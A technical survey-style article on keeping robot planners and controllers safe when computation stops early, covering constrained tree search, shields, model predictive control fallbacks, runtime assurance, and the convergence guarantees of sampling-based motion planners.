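In one problem, a robot on a line must stop in a narrow interval between a cliff and a pit, but it doesn't know its starting position precisely enough to jump there safely. Zhitnikov and Indelman report in their preprint that, with only 15 simulations per decision, the price-based planner crashed in 16 of 70 runs and the pruning planner in none. Zero crashes in 70 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so the difference is clear despite the small number of runs. The pruning planner was safer but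 had a lower average return, −115 against −76 for the price-based planner. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the pruning planner consistently finds actions with better returns.

In another problem, a robot vacuum cleaner had to reach an exit while avoiding a forbidden area, with 1,000 simulations per decision. Neither planner entered the area in 70 runs, but the price-based one never reached the exit. Its average return was −46,500, against −28,086 for the pruning planner. Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute this to averaging in the tree search. While exploring, the search also tries dangerous actions, and their cost lowers the value of every node above them. The robot therefore tends to stay far from the forbidden area, where even a badly chosen action would be harmless. Jamgochian and colleagues had also found that passing simulated costs up the tree made their planner too cautious.

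When a penalty-based planner stops early, too low a penalty leads to crashes, while a high penalty combined with averaging can keep the robot from doing its job.

The preprint's puck-pushing problem shows how much the gap in the guarantee can matter. A robot must push a puck past obstacles into a goal, with 1,500 simulations per decision. Each row below covers 20 runs of the version that keeps all particles.

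| Required probability of safety (q) | Test before the reading | Runs without a collision | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | no | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, every belief in the tree was completely safe according to its particles, yet the robot collided in 16 of 20 runs. The search had tested only the readings it sampled, and the real readings were different. Adding the test before the reading removed the collisions, but the puck never reached the goal. At q = 0.7 the planner balanced safety and reaching the goal better, though collisions in 30% of runs would be unacceptable for most robots.

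### Learning the danger beforehand

Parthasarathy and colleagues tune the penalty for safety violations before the robot starts work. Their planner, C-MCTS, assumes two simulators, an accurate one that is too slow to use while the robot is acting and a faster, less accurate one. During training, they adjust the penalty in the accurate simulator, where violations do no harm. The trial runs at different penalties include both risky and cautious behaviour. They use this data to train a group of neural networks, the safety critic, to predict the future safety cost of each action.

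The planner has no penalty on cost to adjust during the search. Before adding an action to the tree, it sums the cost on the path so far and the critic's predicted cost, and leaves the action out if the total exceeds the limit. With an accurate critic, the planner in the two-action example would reject the risky action before the first simulation.

If the predictions of the critic's networks differ by more than a set tolerance, the planner ignores them and keeps the action in the tree. It therefore treats an action as safe when the critic is most uncertain about it. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.1 in one test, the planner ignored most of the predictions and exceeded its cost limit. With a looser tolerance of 0.5, it stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations.

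Parthasarathy and colleagues tested C-MCTS on Rocksample, a standard problem in which a rover decides which rocks to examine and collect. Over 100 episodes per configuration, C-MCTS earned more reward than CC-POMCP, exceeded the cost limit in fewer episodes and kept its average cost just under the limit. They also tested ordinary tree search with the best penalty weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) already known. Its average cost was close to the limit, but many individual episodes exceeded it, so even the best weight limits only the average cost.

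The critic's reliability depends on its training. When the simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor by up to 32.5%, the critic relied too heavily on the sensor and the rover broke its limit. An error of up to 11.7% did less harm. Training with too short a planning horizon also led to violations. Parthasarathy and colleagues retrain the critic until the planner meets the limit in an evaluation. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't bound the critic's error in situations the evaluation doesn't cover.

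*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) also uses neural networks, but it limits the probability of failure instead of an average cost. It builds on an AlphaZero-style search over beliefs. One network output estimates the probability of failure from a given belief, and the search compares this estimate with a threshold that it adapts as it runs. The planner can therefore estimate the danger as early as the first simulation, before the search has sampled any failures.

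Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the size of the network's error is unknown once the robot leaves the simulator. They add that the search refines its failure estimates as it runs, so it may accept an action and later find it dangerous. ConstrainedZero does not remove that action's earlier results from the averages. Kurečka and colleagues add that ConstrainedZero always returns a single action, never a random mix. In the two-action example, it would have to choose the safe action and earn 0.5 instead of 0.67, which is a small loss if it means no single decision carries a 30% risk.

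### Keeping the whole trade-off

Threshold UCT, the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, avoids the search for a price by storing a curve at every node of the best combinations of expected cost and expected reward that the search has found from there. In the two-action example, the curve is a line from (0, 0.5) for the safe action to (0.3, 1) for the risky one. A limit of 0.1 is a third of the way along that line, so the planner takes the risky action with probability 1/3, for an expected reward of 0.67. After each real action, it divides the remaining allowance among the possible outcomes according to their curves, which corrects the error in CC-POMCP.

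The curves still come from simulations. If the planner has simulated the risky action five times, there is a 17% chance that none of those simulations failed and that it therefore estimates the action's risk as zero. The planner also adds the point (0, 0) to the curve of every new node, in effect assuming that a policy with no cost exists there. This encourages exploration, but it can make unexplored parts of the tree look safer than they are.

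Its safety theorem is asymptotic. For every ε > 0, some number of simulations per decision keeps the expected cost at or below c + ε, but the theorem doesn't specify that number. The proof requires the search to visit every possible history many times, but the exploration bonus guarantees a neglected action only about log N of N visits. Over many steps, this makes the number of simulations needed grow as nested exponentials, as on the D-chain.

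Kurečka and colleagues tested the planner on about 4,000 configurations, with 300 runs of each. In the "avoid" task, an agent collects gold in a maze with traps that may destroy it. In the "soft" version, each trap adds a fixed cost and the agent carries on. In the Manhattan task, a vehicle accepts or refuses maintenance jobs and is penalized for arriving late. The table gives results for the shortest and longest time limits. A planner met the safety limit in a configuration if its average cost over the runs did not exceed that limit.

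| Task | CC-POMCP: simulations per decision | Limit kept | Threshold UCT: simulations per decision | Limit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small mazes | 500 | 58% | 181 | 70% |
| | 2,298 | 59% | 705 | 78% |
| Avoid, large mazes | 584 | 73% | 283 | 49% |
| | 2,634 | 77% | 1,017 | 76% |
| Soft, large mazes | 560 | 90% | 278 | 86% |
| | 2,587 | 91% | 1,042 | 81% |
| Manhattan | 78 | 93% | 93 | 72% |
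| | 349 | 94% | 387 | 75% |

Neither planner reliably met its safety limit at these budgets. In the large mazes with deadly traps, Threshold UCT met the limit in only half of the configurations when given the least time, but it improved greatly with more. CC-POMCP's results hardly changed with the budget. It did best in Manhattan, but mainly because it refused almost all the jobs, and Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much there. RAMCP, an older planner that searches for reward alone and considers cost only when choosing the final action, met the limit in about a quarter of the Manhattan configurations even with the most time.

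The fall from 86% to 81% in the soft task is less alarming because Threshold UCT met the limit in practically all of these configurations under a looser statistical test, which allows an excess of 0.05. The planner mixes its actions so that the expected cost equals the limit, and any underestimate of the cost then puts it slightly over. A user who needs the limit to hold at a small compute budget could give the planner a stricter one, although the theorem doesn't establish how much stricter it should be.

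### Shields

A shield is a rule, often computed before the robot starts, that blocks unsafe actions whatever the planner recommends. The strictest version requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. The computation starts with all states in which no accident has happened. It repeatedly removes every state that has no action certain to keep the robot in the remaining set, until no such states remain. The shield then permits only actions certain to keep the robot in the final set.

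Threshold UCT and C-MCTS treat an untested action as safe until shown otherwise, whereas a strict shield permits an action only if the computation has already shown it to be safe. A shielded planner can therefore stop after one simulation, or none, and still act safely, provided that the model includes every transition that can happen. Some controllers are similarly independent of the compute budget because they keep a safe plan in reserve.

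The computation has to cover every relevant state, but nearly all of the large mazes' roughly 10¹⁷ states differ only in which pieces of gold remain. The danger from traps depends only on the agent's position, and a 25 × 25 maze has 625 squares. The designer could quickly compute a strict shield for those squares, blocking any move that might end on a trap, including by sliding sideways. This shortcut works only if danger depends on a small part of the state. It is harder to use when the robot doesn't know its position, because the shield must then cover beliefs or sets of possible positions.

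Where the shield acts also matters. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise two methods from 2023 that combine shields with tree search under partial observability, because the search still considers actions that the shield forbids. It may then send the robot towards a shortcut that the shield will block once the robot arrives. With a strict shield, the robot stays safe but wastes the trip. Applying the shield at every node of the tree would avoid this.

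A strict shield also blocks risks that the limit would allow. In the staircase example, it always sends the delivery robot the long way, which earns 5 points per trip, although the 0.1% limit would allow an average of 5.14.

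## How do controllers keep their constraints when the solver runs out of time?

A controller can keep its constraints when its solver runs out of time if it already has a safe plan. The usual design reuses the rest of the previous plan, which is still safe after the controller carries out the first step. Some newer solvers also keep every intermediate answer within the constraints, so the controller can use whatever answer the solver has reached. Both approaches also need a model that predicts the machine's next state well.

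### Plan ahead, take one step, plan again

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of inputs, such as motor forces, applies the first one, measures the result and plans again. Engineers use it for industrial processes, road vehicles and drones. In the linear version that Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, sets out, the model predicts the next state as Ax + Bu for a state x and an input u. At each step, the solver looks for the inputs u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ that minimise

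ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ),

where n is the number of steps in the horizon. The step cost ℓ is typically the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort, and F stands for the cost of everything after the horizon. Every state and input in the plan must stay within fixed limits.

A short horizon can leave a controller with no way to keep its constraints, even if the solver always finishes. Fink's example amounts to a cart on a track that ends at position 10. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds and can change the cart's speed by at most 1. The cart starts near position 7.3, moving towards the end at speed 10, and the controller plans five steps ahead. The solver finds a plan at each of the first five steps, but none exists at the sixth. Stopping from speed 10 takes ten steps and 2.75 units of track, so the cart has to brake as hard as it can from position 7.25 onwards (Fink seems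 to have rounded the starting position). But even without braking, the cart would only reach 9.75 within the five-step horizon, so the controller brakes too gently.

Recursive feasibility rules this out by guaranteeing that if the controller's problem is solvable at one step, it is also solvable at the next. The standard way to get this property is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of permitted states where some permitted input always keeps the system inside the set. A terminal control law, κ, supplies that input. For the cart, the terminal set contains the states from which it can still stop in time.

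If the last plan was u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, the fallback one step later is u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, κ(xₙ). The controller has already checked all but the last of these inputs, and the last one keeps the system in the terminal set. So the fallback is ready before the solver starts. When Fink adds a terminal set to the example, the cart brakes fully from the start and stays on the track.

### Why a poor plan is enough

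In 1999 Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings showed that a controller can bring a system to its target with suboptimal plans. Each plan only has to be feasible, meaning it respects all the constraints, and do no worse than the fallback on the controller's objective.

Suppose the current plan costs J. The fallback at the next step leaves out the first step's cost ℓ(x₀, u₀), adds a final step with cost ℓ(xₙ, κ(xₙ)), and replaces F(xₙ) with F(xₙ₊₁). The designer chooses F so that

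F(xₙ₊₁) ≤ F(xₙ) − ℓ(xₙ, κ(xₙ)).

The changes at the end of the plan then do not increase the total cost, so the fallback has a cost of at most J − ℓ(x₀, u₀). The same bound holds for any plan the solver finds that is no worse than the fallback. If the first plan has a cost of 100, the costs of all the steps the system ever takes add up to at most 100. The cost per step must therefore go to zero, and the system approaches its target even if the solver never improves on the fallback.

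*On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) turns this into an algorithm for nonlinear systems, where the solver may not find the best plan in time. The solver starts from the fallback and returns either a better plan or the fallback itself. Close to the target, the plan's cost must also be at most F, which prevents needlessly large inputs.

Allan and colleagues prove that the controller still works under sufficiently small disturbances, but their theorem doesn't specify how small. It also allows hard limits only on inputs and on the state at the end of the plan. They replace other state limits with penalties, because a disturbance can push the system to a state from which no input can satisfy those limits. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011) proved a similar result earlier, under stronger assumptions, in *Conditions under which suboptimal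 nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*.

The convergence proof doesn't have to use the cost function. Bemporad, Bernardini and Patrinos (2015), in *A Convex Feasibility Approach to Anytime Model Predictive Control*, add up how far each state in a plan lies outside a target region. They require a new plan's total to be no greater than what remains of the old plan's total. The system then approaches the region whatever the solver optimises and however early it stops. As printed, their condition leaves the present state out of the new total, so a controller could satisfy it while postponing its move toward the region at every step. Including the present state fixes this, and the fallback still meets the condition.

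### A solver that can stop anywhere

With a fallback, a timeout is safe, but the solver's unfinished work is lost. A controller that times out repeatedly also keeps applying inputs it chose earlier and can't respond to new measurements. Robust-to-Early-Termination (REAP) optimisation makes the unfinished work usable. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Optimization-Based Control Tasks in Cyber-Physical Systems With Limited Computing Capacity*, describe the method, which works as follows:

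1. Write every constraint as g(u) ≤ 0, where u is the whole sequence of inputs, and tighten it slightly to g(u) ≤ −1/β for a large number β.
2. Add a penalty, called a barrier function, to the cost. For each constraint the penalty simplifies to −λ · ln(−β · g(u)), where λ is an adjustable weight. It is zero at the tightened limit and grows without bound as the plan approaches the real one.
3. Start from a feasible plan, normally the fallback.
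4. Move the plan continuously in the direction that lowers the cost plus penalties, at a rate σ. Meanwhile, raise λ for each constraint whose tightened limit the plan exceeds, and lower it for the others, but never below zero.
5. When time runs out, stop and apply the first input.

For example, suppose a drone's input must stay below 0.05 and β is 1,000. The penalty is zero at the tightened limit of 0.049, 2.3λ at 0.0499 and 6.9λ at 0.049999. Because the penalty keeps growing as the input approaches 0.05, a plan that moves continuously never crosses that limit, so the solver can stop at any moment. Given enough time, the solver converges to the best plan within the tightened limits.

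Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested this with two electric motors controlled by one processor. Each controller should update every 20 milliseconds, but fully solving its problem took about 150 milliseconds, so the two could update only every 300 milliseconds. Compared with an ideal controller updating every 20 milliseconds, this increased the squared tracking error by 39% for one motor and 62% for the other. With REAP, both controllers updated every 20 milliseconds using unfinished solutions, and the increases were 4% and 9%.

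### The step size problem

A digital computer moves a plan in discrete steps rather than continuously, and a step can jump over the barrier. In the drone example, a step of 0.002 from 0.049 ends at 0.051, beyond the limit. The penalty is undefined there because it would require the logarithm of a negative number.

Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control*, point out that the original safety proof assumed continuous computation. Earlier work recommended a sufficiently small step but gave no method for finding one. They adapt σ at every step so that the plan moves no further than its distance from the nearest limit. In the example, a step starting at 0.049 could then be at most 0.001. A similar rule keeps the weights from becoming negative.

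The researchers tested the rule in 1,000 simulated flights of a small drone, the Parrot Bebop 2, from random starting points near its target. The controller updated every 0.2 seconds and planned ten steps ahead.

| Rate σ | Flights that broke a limit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% |
| 0.005 | 48.9% |
| 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0% |
| Adapted at every step | 0% |

The tiny fixed rate is safe because the solver hardly changes the fallback, so the drone in effect follows the terminal control law. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh did not test any fixed rate between that one and 0.005, so a rate such as 0.0001 might have kept the drone within its limits and still improved the plan. The adaptive rule avoids having to find such a rate for each new situation.

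In another simulation, the cost stayed within 0.3% of the optimum even when the solver had only half the control period. The method also controlled a real drone, with computing time that varied from one control period to the next. The solver completed 37 steps on average before it had to stop, and the drone stayed within its limits throughout. But the computations ran on a powerful desktop computer, so the flight did not test the method on the kind of small processor it was designed for.

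The printed rule needs a small correction. For a limit of the form η·u + γ ≤ 0, it lets the plan move by up to its distance from the limit divided by the length of η, so the plan can cross the limit if that length is below 1. For the drone's sideways position one control step ahead, the length is about 0.14, so this limit alone would allow a move of about seven times the distance. Dividing both η and γ by the length of η makes the rule safe without changing the constraint.

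The proof that the solver converges to the best plan has a gap that is harder to close. It uses an inequality that can fail when a step overshoots the optimum. The corrected rule would still keep the plan within its limits, so the gap affects the plan's quality, not its safety.

### Which shortcuts keep the constraints

Other controllers save computing time by running a fixed number of solver iterations at each step. Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis (2025), in *Safe-by-Design*, note that this sacrifices optimality and feasibility, so the usual stability proofs may no longer apply. The method also assumes there is always time for that many iterations, which may not be true on a shared processor.

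Other methods replace the constraints with a relaxed barrier, a penalty that stays finite beyond the limit. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh report that these methods guarantee stability with very few iterations but do not, in general, satisfy the constraints. Dual methods adjust weights on the constraints and derive a plan from those weights. Bemporad and colleagues warn that such a method can return an infeasible plan if interrupted. Tree search with an adjustable weight on risk has the same problem.

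A safety margin can keep an inexact solver's answer within the constraints. *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) estimates how much the solver's answer may violate the constraints and tightens them enough to cover that error. Bemporad and colleagues instead use bisection to search for the lowest achievable objective value. In each round, the controller checks whether a feasible plan exists with a value below the midpoint of the current range, keeps any plan it finds, and halves the range. Reducing a range of 100 to 0.1 takes ten rounds, and the controller can stop at any time and use the best feasible plan found so far.

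| Method | Result if the solver stops early | Constraints guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of iterations | An approximate plan | Not in general |
| Relaxed barrier | A plan that may cross a limit at finite cost | Not in general |
| Dual method | A plan based on unfinished weights | No |
| Tightened constraints | A plan with some remaining error | Yes, once the error is smaller than the margin |
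| Bisection over feasible plans | The best feasible plan so far | Yes |
| REAP with adapted, correctly scaled steps | The latest plan | Yes |

All the guarantees in the last column assume that the model is correct. Several of the negative verdicts come from researchers proposing a rival method. These verdicts concern what is proved in general, so a fixed-iteration controller may still keep its constraints on a particular machine.

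### Doing the hard work beforehand

Olucak and colleagues reduce the problem the controller has to solve at each step. Before operation, they compute two polynomials. One, V, approximates the total future cost from each state. The other, h, defines a safe region as the states where h(x) ≤ 0. The controller then looks only an instant ahead. It chooses the input that minimises the immediate cost plus the rate at which V changes, subject to

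rate of change of h ≤ a · (−h(x)),

where a is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the edge it may not go any further.

They tested this by simulating turns of a satellite similar to the Hubble telescope. Ordinary nonlinear MPC with a 100-step horizon has 906 unknowns in this problem, while the new controller has three, one for each torque. In the table, the time to settle and the total cost are averages over three turns.

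| Controller | Mean computing time | Longest computing time | Time to settle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nonlinear MPC | 1,009 ms | 11,842 ms | 2,587 s | 89.8 |
| One solver iteration per step | 51 ms | 586 ms | 2,587 s | 89.8 |
| Safe-by-Design | 0.003 ms | 0.02 ms | 2,276 s | 88.8 |
| Precomputed control law, no solver | – | – | 4,297 s | 145.7 |

The simulation updated the torques every 100 milliseconds, so ordinary MPC was far too slow. The version with one iteration per step was usually fast enough but sometimes missed the deadline. Precomputation for the new controller took 72 seconds. In a harder test, the telescope had to point at least 20 degrees away from a forbidden direction, and it did so in all 100 simulated runs.

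The control law in the last row is a by-product of the precomputation. It needs no solver and keeps the satellite in the safe region, but it takes almost twice as long to settle and its cost is 64% higher. It could serve as a fallback if the solver failed to finish even the small problem in time.

Olucak and colleagues say that a limit on the solver's running time is possible for problems of this type, but they don't derive one. Their safety theorem also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the simulated controller held each torque for a tenth of a second. As with the first version of REAP, the theory doesn't cover the step from continuous to discrete time, though here that step concerns the satellite's motion between updates. The simulations used the same equations of motion as the controller, so they didn't test the effect of errors in the model.

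### Search with a deadline

The same kind of fallback works for planners that choose among separate actions. Real-time heuristic search must return an action within a fixed time, usually long before it has found a complete path to the goal. A standard algorithm, LSS-LRTA*, examines a set number of states, moves towards the most promising one and repeats. In a finite world it eventually reaches the goal, provided that the goal can be reached from every state, but a car can no longer reach its goal if it is going too fast to avoid a wall.

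*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) tested the algorithm on a racetrack with inertia and on a grid full of moving obstacles. The algorithm could not keep the agent safe even when it could examine 1,000 states per action. The racetrack is especially dangerous because the algorithm's estimate of the remaining distance to the goal favours going fast.

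To make the search safer, Cserna and colleagues ask the user to specify which states are safe. On the racetrack these are states where the car is stopped, and on the grid they are bunkers that obstacles can't enter. A state is "comfortable" if it is safe or if the planner has found a path from it to a safe state. When it can, the planner moves only to comfortable states, so it has a fallback much like the one in MPC.

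Their simplest method first searches every path up to k steps long. They prove that it keeps the agent comfortable if the agent starts comfortable, always has a comfortable state within k steps, and has enough budget to finish the k-step search. A user can check whether the budget is large enough. In an empty part of the grid, a ten-step search examines 670 combinations of position and time, so a budget of 1,000 is enough. On the racetrack, a ten-step search limits the car to speed 9, because the search could not show in time that the car can stop from a higher speed.

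Searching all directions equally wastes time on unpromising paths. SafeRTS, the more advanced algorithm, alternates between searching for a way to the goal and trying to prove that the most promising state is comfortable. It starts with ten states for each task. If a proof fails, it doubles this number for the next attempt, and if one succeeds, it goes back to ten. When searching for a proof, it follows an estimate of the distance to safety, which on the racetrack is the number of steps the car needs to stop. If SafeRTS finds no safe path, the agent stays where it is in domains that allow this, and otherwise the algorithm gives up.

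Cserna and colleagues report that the new methods did far better than conventional ones on both problems. Cserna, Gall and Ruml later redesigned the approach in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) and proved that the new version performs at least as well as SafeRTS. The guarantee is only as good as the user's definition of safety, though. For example, an agent in a bunker can't be hit, but the traffic outside may keep it from ever reaching the goal.

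### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance applies the fallback principle to controllers that nobody can verify. A complex controller operates the machine while a monitor watches it. Before danger becomes unavoidable, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that has been proven safe. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Unlike a shield for tree search, which blocks single actions, the monitor replaces the whole controller. The complex controller could be a tree search stopped after any number of simulations, and the safety argument would not depend on any theorem about the search.

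The monitor has to switch from the complex controller to braking while the cart still has room to stop. Suppose Fink's cart is moving at speed 9 and the monitor checks it once per step. Braking from this speed takes 2.25 units of track. But if the complex controller stays in charge for one more step, the cart could move 0.45 units and reach speed 10, from which braking takes 2.75 units. The monitor must therefore switch when less than 3.2 units of track are left, even if the complex controller was about to brake anyway.

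A command governor is a less intrusive alternative that leaves a stable controller in place and changes the commands it receives only when they would break a limit. In *ROTEC*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and colleagues (2022) describe a governor that still yields a safe command when its calculation is stopped early. They tested it in simulations of a vehicle at risk of rolling over, but left the proof for discrete steps to future work.

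### Margins, starting points and models

These methods give up some performance for safety. Tightened constraints rule out some good plans, and a small terminal set rules out some starting states. For example, if Fink's cart had to stop at its target within five steps, no plan would exist at speed 10, because the cart can slow by only 5 in that time. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's step rule is also more cautious than necessary, because it limits moves near a constraint even when they lead away from it.

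All these fallbacks need a safe initial plan, because at the first step there is no earlier plan to reuse. A sudden change of target can also leave the controller without a plan it can reuse, because the new terminal set may be out of reach within the horizon. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh use an additional program, a feasibility governor, to ensure that the first plan is feasible.

The shifted plan is also guaranteed to be safe only if the machine ends up where the model predicted. In Fink's example, the cart starts in a state from which it can only just stop, so any push towards the end of the track will make it overrun. Robust MPC keeps a margin for the worst disturbance the designer expects. If the cart could move up to 0.01 units further than predicted at each step, it would need 2.85 units to stop from speed 10 instead of 2.75. A larger disturbance than expected could still push it past the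 limit. Stochastic MPC often uses smaller margins and accepts a small probability of breaking a constraint.

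## How good is a robot's path after finitely many random samples?

After finitely many random samples, a robot's path should be free of collisions, but it may be much longer than necessary. Sampling-based motion planners check each piece of a path for collisions before returning it, so only the path's length, or whatever else the planner minimizes, depends on convergence as samples increase. Researchers have proved bounds on path length for finite numbers of samples, but these bounds can require hundreds of times as many samples as tests show are needed, and the excess grows with the number of joints.

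### Random points and short connections

A motion planner looks for a continuous movement from a start to a goal. It describes the robot by its configuration, a list of numbers that fixes the position of every part. A round delivery robot needs two numbers, and an arm with seven joints needs seven. The obstacles form complicated regions in the space of all configurations, and Karaman and Frazzoli (2011) explain in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning* that algorithms that compute these regions exactly are too slow for practical use. Sampling-based planners need only a collision checker, a program that tests whether the robot would hit anything in a given configuration or on a short move between two.

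Karaman and Frazzoli's PRM* improves an earlier method, the probabilistic roadmap (PRM):

1. Draw n random configurations and keep those without a collision.
2. Connect every pair closer together than a radius r, if the straight line between them passes the collision check.
3. Find the shortest route from start to goal in the resulting network.

The radius shrinks as n grows:

r(n) = γ · (log n / n)^(1/d),

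where d is the number of dimensions and γ is a constant that depends on d and the volume of free space. With the smallest γ that Bekris and Shome (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-based Planners*, list for PRM*, the radius in an empty unit square is 0.115 at 1,000 samples and 0.015 at 100,000. A sample then has about 41 and 69 neighbours within reach, so the network stays manageable. A fixed radius would also lead to the best path eventually, but the number of connections would grow with the square of n.

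RRT* builds on the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which grows outwards from the start. Each iteration draws a random configuration, finds the nearest point in the tree and adds a new point a short step from there towards the random one. RRT never changes that first connection. RRT* instead connects the new point through whichever tree point within the radius gives it the shortest path from the start. It then reconnects any neighbour through the new point if that shortens the neighbour's path. RRT* is an anytime planner, and Karaman and Frazzoli report that it has controlled a full-size robotic forklift.

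### Finding a path and finding the best one

A planner is probabilistically complete if its probability of finding a path, when one exists, goes to one as the number of samples goes to infinity. It is asymptotically optimal if the cost of its path also converges to the minimum. The proofs assume that some path keeps a positive distance, called its clearance, from all obstacles, because random samples would never hit a gap with no width.

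The usual proof places a row of small balls along a good path. If every ball contains a sample and the radius is large enough to connect neighbouring balls, PRM* finds a path at least as short as the one through those samples. Suppose there are 20 separate balls, each with 0.1% of the free space. The chance that all of them contain a sample is about

(1 − 0.999ⁿ)²⁰,

which is 0.01% at 1,000 samples, 87% at 5,000 and 99.9% at 10,000. Once the samples are numerous enough, the chance of failure falls exponentially. But the number required depends on the size of the balls, and halving their radius divides their volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 128 in seven.

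RRT is probabilistically complete, but Karaman and Frazzoli proved that its path cost almost surely converges to a value above the optimum, so more computing time doesn't fix a bad RRT path. They also proved that any sampling-based planner converges to the optimum either in almost every run or in almost none. Consequently, as Gammell and Strub (2021) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Sampling-Based Motion Planning Methods*, running RRT repeatedly and keeping the best path doesn't guarantee convergence either. Even RRT* and PRM* almost never contain an exactly optimal path after finitely many samples, because the chance of drawing points exactly on it is zero.

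Some robots have dynamics that make it hard to connect two given states. One simple planner for these robots picks a random point in its tree and applies a random control for a random time. Bekris and Shome report that this planner is asymptotically optimal but converges too slowly to be practical.

### What can still go wrong

Unlike constrained tree search, PRM* and RRT* can stop early without returning an unsafe answer, because every connection in the returned path has already passed the collision check.

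Collision checks also have limited resolution, because many programs test a series of positions along each connection and assume that the movement between them is safe. For a round robot with a radius of 20 cm moving in a straight line, tests every 5 cm leave a strip at most 1.6 mm wide unchecked on each side. Tests every 30 cm leave almost 7 cm unchecked. On an arm one metre long, a turn of 5° between tests moves the hand by about 9 cm. Extra samples do not fix this, because the program tests the new connections at the same spacing. The robot may also collide if the map is wrong or if it does not follow the path accurately.

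The planner may also have no path when time runs out. The robot then needs a fallback, such as staying where it is. It can't use probabilistic completeness to determine whether no path exists or the planner needs more samples.

### A gap in the proof for RRT*

In *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT*, Solovey, Janson and colleagues (2019) found a gap in Karaman and Frazzoli's proof for RRT*, which had stood for most of a decade. The proof uses a row of balls, as for PRM*, but the order of the samples matters in a growing tree. To extend a path from one ball to the next, RRT* should sample the first ball before the second. Karaman and Frazzoli showed that each pair of neighbouring balls contains two samples in the right order, and concluded that RRT* would find a path through the whole row.

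Even if samples fall in the right order in each pair of neighbouring balls, they may not form a sequence that runs through all the balls in order. Suppose balls A, B and C lie in that order from start to goal, and successive samples fall in B, C, A and B. The sample in A comes before the second one in B, and the first one in B comes before the one in C. But no sequence runs from A through B to C, because the only sample in C came before the only one in A. The tree may even have reached A from B, in the wrong direction. RRT* reconnects only the neighbours of a new point, so it may need many more samples to reverse a long chain. PRM* avoids the problem because it draws all its samples before connecting them.

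Solovey and colleagues repaired the proof by dividing the run into time windows, one for each ball, and requiring a sample in each ball during its own window. This changes the radius:

| | Connection radius | Samples available to each ball |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof | γ · (log n / n)^(1/d) | all n |
| Repaired proof | γ′ · (log n / n)^(1/(d+1)) | only those in its window |

The new exponent follows from counting samples. Smaller balls mean more balls along the path, so the number of windows is proportional to 1/r and each window contains about n · r samples. A ball's volume is proportional to r^d, so the expected number of useful samples per ball is proportional to n · r^(d+1) instead of n · r^d. In both proofs, the expected number has to grow like log n.

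The repaired theorem states convergence in probability rather than the almost sure convergence claimed in the original. This makes no practical difference, because the length of the best path in an RRT* run never increases, and for such a sequence convergence in probability implies almost sure convergence.

The error in the proof did not make any path unsafe. Robots using RRT* had followed paths that passed their collision checks. Those paths came from finite runs, to which the limit theorem never applied, so their success was not evidence for the theorem and the gap in its proof was no reason to doubt the robots' results. Solovey and colleagues leave open whether RRT* converges with the original, smaller radius, because a complete chain in the right order is sufficient for a good path but not necessary.

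The larger radius could even make paths worse when compute is fixed. At 10,000 samples, ignoring the constants, the larger radius gives each new point about ten times as many neighbours in two dimensions and 2.7 times as many in six. Each neighbour may need a collision check, so the planner may have time for fewer samples.

The gap matters more when the planner's cost function measures safety. Solovey and colleagues mention an extension of RRT* that plans paths that break safety rules as little as possible, and its optimality guarantee relied on the original analysis. This planner can return a path that breaks the rules more than necessary, and the proof that it would eventually stop doing so was incomplete.

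### Four times the samples, or 128 times

In *Fast Marching Tree*, Janson, Schmerling and colleagues (2015) proved what they believe to be the first convergence rate for an asymptotically optimal motion planner. Their algorithm, FMT*, draws a fixed number of samples and grows a tree outwards from the start. For each new point, it picks the connection that would be best if there were no obstacles, and checks only that connection for collisions. If the check fails, it leaves the point for later. This saves many checks but sometimes produces poor connections, which become vanishingly rare as the number of samples grows. In simulations in two to seven dimensions, FMT* found better paths than PRM* and RRT* in the same time. Unlike RRT*, the basic version of FMT* is not an anytime planner.

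The rate applies to a cube without any obstacles, with the start in the centre and the goal in a corner. For one choice of radius, the probability that the path is more than a chosen percentage too long is of order

n^(−1/d + ρ),

where ρ is an arbitrarily small positive number. Ignoring ρ, halving this bound takes 2^d times as many samples, which is 4 times in two dimensions and 128 times in seven. Reducing it to a hundredth takes 10,000 times as many in two dimensions and 10¹⁴ times as many in seven. The same rate holds for PRM*.

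This result bounds the chance of a bad path but doesn't give the rate at which the extra length shrinks. Janson and colleagues have not studied how tight the bound is, and they warn that other terms in their proof may dominate at finite n. Obstacles could slow convergence.

For samples spread evenly instead of randomly, a bound from 2018 does cover the extra length. Deshpande and How (2026), in *Dispersive Forward Tree Search for Optimal Control*, restate it. If D is the radius of the largest ball without a sample and r is the connection radius, the path is longer than the best one with enough clearance by a fraction of at most

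2D / (r − 2D).

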